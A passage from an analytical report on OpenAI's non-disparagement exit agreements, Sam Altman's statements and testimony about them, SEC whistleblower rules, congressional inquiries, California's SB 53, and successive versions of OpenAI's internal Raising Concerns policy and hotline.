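The invitation to contact Altman was a poor remedy. A former employee had to tell the head of the company that she was worried about being free to criticise it, while the company still controlled whether she could sell her equity. That would have discouraged people from writing, especially those with the most to say. Altman also didn't specify whether "fix" meant releasing people from the ban on criticism or only confirming that their equity was safe.

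To its credit, OpenAI improved on the offer within four days. On 22 May the company told Vox that it was identifying former employees and contacting them itself. Vox, which had just published the documents as evidence against Altman, called this a huge step forward from his apology.

### The staff meeting and Markov's account

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap, three of the four executives whose signatures Vox had found, answered questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. The meeting was better than a post on X because employees could ask follow-up questions, but Bloomberg didn't report what the executives answered.

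In a court declaration a year later, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, described what Altman had told staff. According to Futurism, Markov said that at an all-hands meeting just before Vox published the documents, Altman said he had no knowledge of the clause. This sounds like the meeting of 22 May, but Futurism gave no date, and Altman may have addressed staff more than once that week.

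Markov alleged in his declaration that Altman lied about how much he knew of the practice of forcing departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. People normally make such declarations under penalty of perjury, so Markov's carries more weight than an anonymous quote. He also had something to lose by making the accusation. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that a large part of Markov's savings was in OpenAI equity, which would fall in value if Musk won.

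Accounts differ on exactly what Altman denied. Markov's own words concern the practice of making people sign, Futurism wrote of the clause, and The Decoder wrote that Altman had denied knowing of the agreements. Altman's post on X was about cancelling equity. The incorporation papers with his signature required departing employees to sign a release or lose their equity, but Lightcap signed the agreement that contained the ban on criticism. If Altman told the meeting that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, his signature is strong evidence that he at least had the chance to know. If he only said that he hadn't known about the lifelong ban on criticism, the signature is much weaker evidence, because a release can exist without such a ban.

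Markov appears to have inferred that Altman lied because he saw Altman deny knowledge and then saw Altman's signature on the documents. Anyone can now check the signature, but it doesn't prove that Altman read what he signed. Markov's declaration is therefore most valuable as evidence that Altman repeated the denial to his own employees, not as independent evidence that the denial was false.

OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation when Goldman asked. The judge did not decide whether Markov was right. She declined to accept the former employees' brief on the grounds that it consisted of factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

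### Altman under oath

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyers immediately challenged his honesty, citing testimony from Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, a former board member, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, had already testified for Musk's side. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she was one of three witnesses that day who suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

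Lopatto and Field (2026), who posted live updates from the courtroom, reported that Musk's lawyer began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The lawyer then went through a list of people who had called Altman a liar. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted the lawyer to move on.

This was sworn testimony, but the question was far too broad to help with the exit agreements. Hardly anyone would answer it differently, and no document could prove the answer false. A useful question would have been whether Altman read the equity clauses before he signed them on 10 April 2023, or when he learned that his staff were using them. The trial transcript and the depositions are the places to look for those questions.

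The verdict doesn't settle what Altman knew about his company's exit papers either. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman within two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that their lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late. Jurors could accept that argument without forming a view on what Altman knew about the exit papers.

### Who answered for it

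Altman's apology contained real admissions. He confirmed that the threat had existed, which many companies would have avoided a day after the story broke, and said it was wrong in itself, not just badly worded. He also accepted that a chief executive should know about such a thing. These admissions made the old terms hard to defend, and OpenAI didn't try to defend them.

Altman's apology didn't mention the incorporation papers, which were still secret when he wrote it. Once Vox had published them, OpenAI needed to explain who had drafted the clauses, whether anyone had briefed Altman before he signed, and who had decided to threaten one departing employee with exclusion from tender offers. The company's "incredibly sorry" statement expressed regret about the delay but didn't explain the cause, and Altman's post of 1 August 2024 dealt only with the remedy. Neither corrected or added to his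 claim that he hadn't known. OpenAI may have had a respectable reason for its silence, since lawyers commonly advise against describing who knew what while former staff might sue, and whistleblowers did complain to the SEC in July 2024.

Altman and Kwon each took the blame in writing, and neither appears to have faced any consequences. In its statements to Vox, OpenAI announced no inquiry and no penalty for anyone. Yoon had recently left the company, but Vox did not connect her departure with the agreements. Ten days after the apology, the board put Altman on its new safety committee. Two years later he was still chief executive, and when Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he would ever fire himself, he said he had "no current plans to do so".

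## Freeing staff to report to regulators

The memo of 23 May 2024 restored most former employees' freedom to criticise OpenAI, but their confidentiality agreements stayed in force. Those agreements cover the evidence a regulator needs, such as test results, e-mails and dates. An employee whose contract forbids her to disclose company information, with no exception for the government, may well conclude that she can't report OpenAI to anyone. The law would often protect her if she did, but she would have to know that and be willing to argue it against her employer's lawyers.

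### The rule against impeding whistleblowers

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. The rule, published in eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It exempts only agreements about certain information from a lawyer's work for a client.

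The SEC doesn't have to show that a company silenced anyone. In 2015 the engineering company KBR settled with the SEC over confidentiality wording that employees could have read as a ban on contacting the agency. The SEC objected to the wording's potential chilling effect, although nobody had alleged that a particular employee was deterred, as Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) noted. OpenAI's main defence over vested equity, that it had never carried out the threat, would therefore not have helped it much here.

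OpenAI was a private company in 2024, but the rule applies to any "person", which the SEC reads to include private companies. In September 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 over its separation agreements (SEC, 2023). According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, this was the agency's first such case against a private company that wasn't a broker or investment adviser. Lawyers have questioned whether the SEC had the authority to write such a broad rule. The National Law Review found one decision, from a federal court in New York, that rejected one version of this argument.

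Another limit is that the rule only protects communication about securities law, which forbids misleading investors, including those in private companies. If OpenAI told investors that it had finished a safety test when it hadn't, a researcher could report that to the SEC. But if she only thinks the test was too short, she probably has no securities violation to report.

### Four alleged faults and OpenAI's answers

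Stephen Kohn, the whistleblower lawyer who had commented on the Right to Warn letter in June, wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024 about a formal complaint against OpenAI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he wrote on behalf of "one or more" people, so there may have been only one whistleblower, although newspapers used the plural.

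*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024) lists four faults in OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI responded in press statements, two versions of its Raising Concerns Policy and a letter it sent to five senators on 31 July 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described that letter in one of their own (U.S. Senate, 2024).

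| Alleged fault | OpenAI's answer | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | It withdrew the clauses, except mutual ones | Whether the mutual clauses contain an exception |
| Staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | Its handbook allows reports to any government agency, and since January 2026 its policy has added that staff needn't notify OpenAI first | Whether older contracts still require consent |
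| Staff had to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke securities law | No specific answer in these documents, only the general permission to report to agencies | Whether staff may show the agreements to anyone else |
| Staff had to give up financial rewards for whistleblowing | No specific answer in these documents | Whether the waiver still applies |

This is how the complainants' lawyers read the contracts, and the SEC hasn't publicly endorsed their reading. But the agency had taken action over similar terms before. It fined Guggenheim Securities $208,912 over a compliance manual that allegedly barred staff from contacting regulators without the company's approval, as Proskauer's *SEC Alleges Employer’s Compliance Manual Violates Rule 21F-17* (2021) reported. A consent requirement is harmful even if the company always agrees, because the employee has to identify herself to the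 people she wants to report.

OpenAI was slow to make clear that staff could report to regulators. In July 2024 its spokesperson said that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", as quoted by PYMNTS. Outsiders couldn't check this because the company didn't publish the policy until October. In the October version, OpenAI wrote that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting to enforcement agencies or giving them documents. That is hard to reconcile with a consent requirement, but an employee whose contract required consent could still have wondered which document to believe. The January 2026 wording is much better on this point.

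OpenAI's silence about rewards is an important omission because a reward can help an employee afford to risk her career. When a whistleblower's information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay her between 10% and 30% of the money collected. On $10 million, that would be $1 million to $3 million, roughly what some OpenAI employees risked losing in equity.

Letting former employees report to regulators doesn't restore their right to a reward for doing so. Monolith's agreements let former employees take part in government investigations but denied them the right to recover money from the agencies, according to the National Law Review. The SEC still found a violation. OpenAI's agreement could therefore allow every report to the SEC and still be faulty if it kept the old waiver of rewards.

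### What OpenAI told staff in July 2024

OpenAI told the five senators that it had informed employees in May that the non-disparagement terms were void, and that it had followed up and updated the relevant documents in July. Warren and Trahan described this as covering all current and former employees, but NDTV reported that OpenAI's letter kept the exception for mutual agreements.

The text of the July notice isn't public. It may have explained that staff could take confidential evidence to the SEC and keep any reward, or it may only have repeated that they could criticise the company. It's also unclear whether The Washington Post's 13 July report of the SEC complaint prompted the notice, because OpenAI didn't tell the senators which came first.

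Monolith told former employees who had signed its agreements that nothing in them limited their ability to receive awards for giving information to the government. The SEC took this into account when it set the fine. If OpenAI's notice included the same assurance, publishing it would have done the company very little harm and addressed much of the complaint.

### The questions from Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's twice in July and requested records. Grassley (2024) asked for answers to three questions by 15 August:

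- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could he see the new versions?
- How many employees had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and did OpenAI grant it?
- How many SEC investigations had the company faced since 2023?

The request for the new agreements was the most useful, because the contracts would show whether OpenAI had removed the consent requirement and the waiver. The number of permission requests would be harder to interpret. Zero requests could mean that employees had nothing to report, that they had reported without asking, or that the requirement had deterred them. A list of refusals would have been very damaging to OpenAI.

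Warren and Trahan, both Democrats, wrote a week later and set a deadline of 22 August. They asked for the May and July messages, the updated documents, and every version of the employee handbook since January 2022. They also asked which document governs if the handbook conflicts with an employment, severance or non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's answer to the consent allegation depended on this point, because a handbook that allows reporting gives staff limited assurance if a signed contract forbids it and takes precedence. The lawmakers' other questions covered the hotline, safety reviews and Altman's outside investments.

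It is unclear whether OpenAI replied to either letter. In October 2024, it published a policy containing part of what the lawmakers had wanted to see. The policy did not include the contracts or make clear which document governs.

### What became of the SEC complaint

No outcome of the complaint is public. An SEC spokesperson said the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. The SEC could have investigated and closed the case, could still be investigating, or might never have started, so its silence is not evidence for or against the complaint.

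Kohn's firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, make the company notify all past and current employees of their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. The fine would probably have mattered least. Monolith paid $225,000 for agreements that 22 people had signed, or about $10,000 each. At that rate, 500 agreements would have cost OpenAI about $5 million. This is only a rough estimate, since the SEC doesn't calculate fines this way, but a company of OpenAI's size could easily have paid that amount.

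A public order would have given staff more than the company's own assurances, because it could have established which clauses broke the rule and bound OpenAI to a remedy. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) credit media coverage with making OpenAI back down over Kokotajlo's equity, and argue that the law offered him little protection. They are campaigning for a new law, but the lack of any public enforcement action fits their account.

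### Who may hear what

OpenAI says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. When it announced its revised policy in January 2026, it said that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements for current and former employees", given the technology's implications for US national security (OpenAI, 2026). The ban does not override the right to make protected disclosures, so what employees may reveal depends heavily on whom they tell.

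| Audience | Opinions based on public facts | Confidential evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator, such as the SEC | Allowed | Allowed in a protected disclosure, without telling OpenAI first |
| Congress | Allowed | Allowed in a protected disclosure; the policy has named Congress since January 2026 |
| A journalist | Nothing in the policy forbids them | Generally forbidden; the policy lists media leaks as misconduct |
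| An outside researcher | Nothing in the policy forbids them | Forbidden unless OpenAI authorises it |

OpenAI's January 2026 policy improves on the October 2024 version by including Congress in its list of outside authorities. The earlier policy covered agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws", which doesn't obviously describe a legislature, so an employee who wanted to help Grassley with his questions would have had to rely on other legal protections.

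The new policy is less explicit about giving evidence to regulators. The old one permitted people to "provide documents or other information" to agencies, while under the new one staff are free to "report concerns". OpenAI also now lists taking its documents outside its computer systems as an example of theft, "unless protected by law". That exception probably covers many documents sent to the SEC, but an employee has to work out what the law protects before she copies anything. OpenAI may not have meant to narrow the permission, and it could fix the problem by restoring the old wording.

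The new wording is also slightly worse for former employees. The October 2024 statement applied to "anyone", while the 2026 policy covers employees, interns, contractors and others providing services to OpenAI, and adds former employees only where EU whistleblower law requires it. The announcement still recognises protected disclosures as an exception to everyone's confidentiality agreement, so former staff can rely on that exception, but the policy's promise against retaliation doesn't clearly extend to them.

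There is a decent case for keeping trade secrets from journalists, because competitors and hostile governments can read whatever a newspaper publishes, while the SEC can examine the details privately. But much of the evidence about safety is confidential even though it doesn't explain how to build a model. A rival would learn little from a memo showing that managers cut a test from six weeks to one, yet staff couldn't give it to a reporter or a university researcher unless an exception applied.

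European law comes somewhat closer to what the Right to Warn signers wanted, which was to be able to go public as a last resort. According to OpenAI's EU appendix, the law may protect disclosure to the media if, for example, an employee has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. These exceptions are limited, but the policy offers no equivalent to workers in San Francisco.

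### When a dangerous practice breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law, a limit the Right to Warn signers objected to. For example, if no law required six weeks of testing and OpenAI never told investors that it would test for that long, the researcher who found the memo about the shortened test may have nothing illegal to report, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

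AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes another risk for staff. The US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who report inside their company but not to the SEC. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to raise concerns internally first, which is often sensible because colleagues can fix a problem faster than an agency can. But an employee who raises a securities complaint only internally has less federal protection than one who also reports it to the SEC.

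OpenAI's own policy goes further than these laws in one respect, by protecting good-faith reports about AI safety even when nobody has broken a rule. But AIWI found no binding language that would make the policy's promises against retaliation enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turns part of that promise into law. It protects certain employees who report potentially catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act. A researcher who believed the shortened test had missed a catastrophic danger could therefore go to the California Attorney General without first finding a law that OpenAI had broken. If she expected only moderate harm, SB 53 would be less likely to help her, and she might have to rely on the state "public policy" exceptions that Kohn described.

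The Act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. A salesperson who came across evidence of such a risk might not qualify. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous channel for these concerns, and took this as a sign that the company treats all employees as covered. A court wouldn't have to adopt that generous reading of the law.

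SB 53 also requires companies to tell employees about their rights, either by notifying them every year or by keeping a notice on display. This is useful because OpenAI's staff long had to guess what their contracts allowed. AIWI found no commitment in the January 2026 policy to an annual notice, or to the monthly updates for whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors that the Act requires. OpenAI may do all of this without writing it into the policy. The policy does link to the Act and to the Attorney General's hotline, so staff who read it can find out how to report externally.

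The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against legislation containing whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets. That concern is reasonable if a law lets employees publish whatever they like, but much weaker if the law protects confidential reports to a government office. OpenAI already tells its staff they may make such reports.

Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would forbid retaliation against AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors for reporting breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category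 would cover some practices that are legal today. The bill would also protect people outside California and outside safety teams.

The bill has support from both parties but was still pending on 5 November 2026. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. For now, an OpenAI employee outside California who wants to report a dangerous but legal practice may have to rely on the company to keep its promise not to punish her.

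## Getting a safety concern from the hotline to someone who can act

Most whistleblowers go to their own employer first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites the SEC, which told Congress in 2021 that three-quarters of its whistleblower award winners had first raised the problem internally. At OpenAI, internal reporting matters even more for dangers that break no law, because the legal protection for reporting them elsewhere is patchy. But a hotline only helps if the report reaches someone who can act on it.

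### A hotline older than the letter

OpenAI says the Integrity Line opened in April 2024 and runs around the clock. The company gave that date almost two years later, but the line existed by 4 June 2024, when OpenAI cited it in its answer to the Right to Warn letter (Android Authority, 2024).

If the April date is right, OpenAI deserves some credit for opening the hotline before the scandal over its exit agreements, and the hotline was not a response to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the letter's signers worked at OpenAI when they asked for an anonymous process, and the hotline would have been about two months old by then. They may not have heard of it, or they may have been thinking of other AI companies, since they addressed the whole industry. But they also asked for something quite different from what OpenAI had.

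| What the signers wanted | What OpenAI's published policies offer |
|---|---|
| Anonymity that users can verify | An anonymous line, with OpenAI's assurance that it can't trace users |
| A route to the board | OpenAI staff may pass a report to a board committee |
| A route to regulators | Nothing through the hotline; staff can contact regulators themselves |
| A route to an independent expert organisation | None |
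| Access for former employees | No general right; an appendix extends the policy's protections to them where EU law requires it |

In October 2024, OpenAI forbade its personnel to seek out the identity of anyone who used the hotline anonymously. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote instead that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity", and the main text of the new policy no longer includes the earlier rule. A technical barrier is better than a rule that managers could break, but OpenAI should have kept both, because metadata is only one way to identify someone. If six people knew the testing schedule for a model and an anonymous report describes it in detail, their manager can make a good guess about who wrote it.

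Users also can't verify the claim about metadata. The hotline's web address isn't on OpenAI's own domain, which suggests that an outside supplier hosts it and makes the claim more believable. An independent audit of the system would be closer to what the signers meant by "verifiably".

### The October 2024 policy

In the first published version of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI promised a "fair, accurate, and timely" investigation of alleged misconduct, which meant breaches of the law, regulations or the employee handbook. Certain categories of report went directly to the board's Audit Committee, though OpenAI didn't say which ones.

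OpenAI made no such promise for concerns about "business or policy decisions", which it said included its strategic priorities, research and product plans, and launches. It wrote that staff concerns about these decisions "should be referred to the appropriate teams" in charge of the subject. This is reasonable for most workplace disagreements. An engineer's concern that a product is too expensive, for example, doesn't need an investigation.

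The policy is much less suited to former employees' complaints. Saunders objected to releasing products and fixing them afterwards, and Leike thought his team got too little computing power. Both complaints concerned launches or priorities. A current employee who raised either one under this policy could expect OpenAI to send it to the people who had made the decision.

The policy listed AI safety among its examples of concerns, but only as violations of "laws, regulation, or company policies". An employee who thought the company's rules were too weak, or who had found a danger that no rule covered, had no violation to report. OpenAI promised to review every concern and take remedial action "as appropriate", but it did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

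The policy contained no deadlines. People who gave their names "may be provided with feedback", case by case, and OpenAI promised none to people who stayed anonymous. The company asked staff not to review or investigate concerns themselves, in case they compromised the official investigation. That request is common in harassment or fraud cases, but it is awkward for a researcher whose only evidence that a test never happened is that she looked for the results and didn't find them.

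Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint turned into a lawsuit. A lawyer can handle a complaint honestly, but her duty is to the company, not to the person who made it.

### What OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent several of them a questionnaire about their whistleblowing systems. OpenAI based its answers on the October 2024 policy. Because the companies were describing themselves, their unflattering answers are the most believable.

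OpenAI said it had no specific timelines for acknowledging a report, updating the person who made it or resolving it. At least one other company claimed the fullest option on the form, with an outcome within 90 days and a right to escalate if the company missed a deadline. OpenAI's answers about former employees were not quite consistent. It left them out when it listed who was protected from retaliation, but in the next relevant answer the only limitation it gave for them was that they had fewer reporting channels because they couldn't, for example, talk to a current HR representative. Having no protection from retaliation would be a more serious limitation than lacking an HR contact.

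OpenAI described a stronger system in some of its answers than in its three-page policy. According to OpenAI, the whistleblowing function could investigate senior management on its own initiative and bring in outside experts without approval. Those are valuable powers, and staff would have been more likely to trust the system if the policy had mentioned them. But when the institute asked how the function got technical expertise, OpenAI selected only the authority to consult its own AI experts, not a budget for external ones. Without that budget, the power to bring in outside experts is of limited use.

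OpenAI also claimed that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. This is hard to find in the text, unless OpenAI meant the part that sends such concerns back to the responsible teams. OpenAI didn't claim that the policy covered misleading statements to regulators or the public about what its AI can do.

### The January 2026 policy

The revised 13-page policy, dated 12 January 2026, has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI defines as good-faith concerns that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes and in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and new risks from a model's growing capabilities. The person raising the concern does not have to show that a rule was broken.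 This fixes the worst feature of the old policy, which treated a concern about a launch as simply a disagreement with management.

OpenAI still prefers that staff raise safety concerns through normal discussion, saying that resolving them takes a lot of context. But staff can go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance now manages. Compliance reviews the concern with "relevant subject matter experts". They may conclude that the appropriate people have made, or are making, the decision. Otherwise, they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release.

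Compliance's stated goal is fairly narrow: to determine whether the right decision makers are acting "based on sufficient information". A concern could therefore be correct and still end at Compliance, if the executives who approved a launch knew about the danger and decided to accept it. There is a good argument for this design. Compliance officers generally can't judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon, and it would be strange to let them overrule the people who can. But they can find out whether a warning reached the person in charge, and a warning not getting that far is probably a common kind of failure.

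The design works less well when the disagreement is about facts. If managers say that a test took place and a researcher says it didn't, somebody has to look at the records. OpenAI writes that the safety process is "not considered a formal investigation". For misconduct, it promises that an investigator will gather documents and interview the people involved, but it promises no equivalent steps for safety concerns.

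The deadlines also apply only to misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge those within 2 business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to follow up and tell the person when the review has finished. The general description of Compliance's job mentions "timely consideration" but gives no time limit.

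For misconduct reports, OpenAI also confirms that the people handling a report have no conflict of interest before assigning it to them. It doesn't promise the same check for the subject matter experts who review safety concerns, although the person who knows most about a model's testing may well have approved it. OpenAI may check for this anyway, but it could easily add a sentence to the policy promising to do so.

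The revision did little for former employees, whom the policy mentions only in its EU appendix. A former employee in California could presumably submit a report, since OpenAI has published the hotline's web address, but OpenAI hasn't promised to do anything with that report.

### A launch without a required test

Suppose Lena, a researcher at OpenAI, believes that the company released a model without testing its ability to help make biological weapons, and that the Preparedness Framework required this test. She has seen the launch schedule and can't find any test results. She reports her concern anonymously through the Integrity Line.

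| | Who handles it | By when | What Lena learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, as misconduct | Staff with "dedicated" investigative functions; the Audit Committee for certain categories | No deadline | No promise, as she hasn't given her name |
| October 2024, as a concern about a launch | The team responsible for the launch | No deadline | No promise |
| January 2026, as misconduct | Usually an investigator from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow |
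| January 2026, as an AI safety concern | Compliance and subject matter experts; possibly leadership or the board's safety committee | No deadline | That the review has finished |

Under either version, a lot depends on how OpenAI classifies her report. In 2024 her best option was to write that somebody had broken company policy on testing, because that counted as misconduct. If she had written that the launch was premature, OpenAI could have treated her report as a concern about a business decision.

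In 2026 the choice is harder because Lena's report fits both categories. OpenAI lists "intentional violations" of its policies on AI testing as misconduct, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern. The difference seems to be whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which she doesn't know. A manager may have cut the test to meet a date, or the safety team may have decided that results from an earlier model were good enough. Finding out would take an investigation, but she only gets one if OpenAI already suspects misconduct.

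If she files on Monday 2 March 2026 and OpenAI treats the report as misconduct, she should hear back by Wednesday and get an update by 1 April. If OpenAI treats it as a safety concern, it could finish the review in June without missing any deadline. The policy doesn't make a launch wait for the review in either case, so even the 30-day update could come too late if she reports the problem a week before the release.

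Still, Lena's position is better than it was in 2024. Compliance has to track her concern and tell her when the matter is closed, and it can escalate the matter above the launch team. Under the old policy, OpenAI could have forwarded her report to that team and told her nothing.

### What California requires of the channel

California's SB 53 took effect in 2026, and OpenAI's revised policy is dated 12 January of that year. The law requires "large frontier developers" to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, noted that OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. The law presumably influenced the revision, though OpenAI hasn't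 given that as the reason.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the channel must accept good-faith reports of two kinds from covered employees:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain types.
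- The company has violated the act, for example by failing to comply with its own published safety framework or by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

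This is better for Lena than the policy. If she is a covered employee and the test was part of the framework OpenAI published under the act, she is entitled to monthly updates, and the directors should see her report within about three months even if Compliance decides not to escalate it. OpenAI could argue that it owes her no updates because its safety reviews aren't formal "investigations". That argument seems weak, since the company can't avoid a legal duty by calling the review something else, but no court has ruled on it.

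The law also makes OpenAI's two categories harder to separate. If breaking the published framework is illegal, it is also a "violation of laws or regulation" on safe AI testing, which OpenAI's policy lists as misconduct even when it is unintentional. Lena could therefore argue that her report belongs with the misconduct cases and their deadlines, but she would first have to know which document the test came from. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and European rules. According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework covers some practices that go beyond legal requirements, so missing a test that appears only in the older framework might not break the law.

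Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching its GPT-5.3-Codex model without keeping safety commitments that California law now makes binding. An internal channel could settle such a dispute sooner if employees use it and OpenAI follows up, because employees can see the test records, while a watchdog has to work from published documents.

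LawAI found some weaknesses in SB 53. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she meets the stricter standard of "reasonable cause to believe". If Lena honestly suspects a danger but has little evidence, and someone identifies her, the law may not protect her. It also doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, which is trivial for OpenAI, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat.

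### AIWI's evaluation

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project founded in 2024, produced the most detailed outside assessment of the policies. It measured the October 2024 version against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It also used the Future of Life Institute's data to compare the text with what OpenAI reported about its practices. Its reviewers included a San Francisco employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation, and Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems.

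AIWI found seven priority problems that would probably deter a well-informed employee from using the system for safety concerns, including the legal team's control, the lack of board oversight and uncertainty about what triggers an independent investigation. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership before publishing them and then discussed them with the company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so the revision doesn't prove that AIWI influenced the final text, though it may have.

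In January 2026 AIWI compared the new policy with its 13 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the result the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company. Anthropic was the only other such company to have published one, and its policy dealt with breaches of its own safety rules.

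The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines. AIWI described the first two as partial solutions. It was more positive about the deadlines, but it didn't mention that OpenAI had placed them under misconduct. For an employee with a safety concern, 2 partial improvements would therefore be a more accurate count than 3 out of 5. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and planned a fuller one, so it may correct this.

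Besides noting the missing commitments to monthly updates, quarterly reports and a yearly notice, AIWI thought SB 53 required a separate escalation process for complaints about senior leaders. Such a process would be good to have, but for these complaints the law only exempts the company from having to share a report with the officer or director accused in it.

Other gaps have more to do with trust than with the law. AIWI found no way for people who disagree with the result to appeal it or take their concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Compliance decides what the committee sees beyond the quarterly reports, and AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives. OpenAI promises only in the EU appendix not to reveal a reporter's identity without her consent. Elsewhere, it shares her information on a "strict need-to-know basis".

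### No figures on use or results

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any data on the Integrity Line. Outsiders don't know how many reports it has received, how many were about AI safety, how long the reviews took, or whether any report changed a launch. AIWI's comparison of six AI companies found that none published information on outcomes, and Transformer reported that OpenAI hadn't committed to doing so. The January 2026 policy doesn't add that commitment.

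The number of reports alone would be easy to misread, because few reports could mean that OpenAI has few problems or that nobody trusts the hotline. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 public companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a high number of reports shouldn't embarrass a company.

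There is some evidence that AI workers don't trust these systems. AIWI interviewed current and former staff across the industry and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's internal channels. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. AIWI didn't say how many of these people worked at OpenAI, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group are probably more suspicious than most, so these findings can't establish how OpenAI's staff feel about the Integrity Line.

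Outsiders would learn much more from a short yearly table showing the number of AI safety concerns, the share that reached the Safety and Security Committee, the median time to finish a review, and how many of the people who gave their names were still at the company a year later. None of this would reveal a trade secret, though OpenAI might have to combine some categories to protect people's identities if the numbers are small. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

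From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report will cover what employees told the state, so it won't include concerns they raised only through the Integrity Line.

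## Giving a board committee power to stop a release

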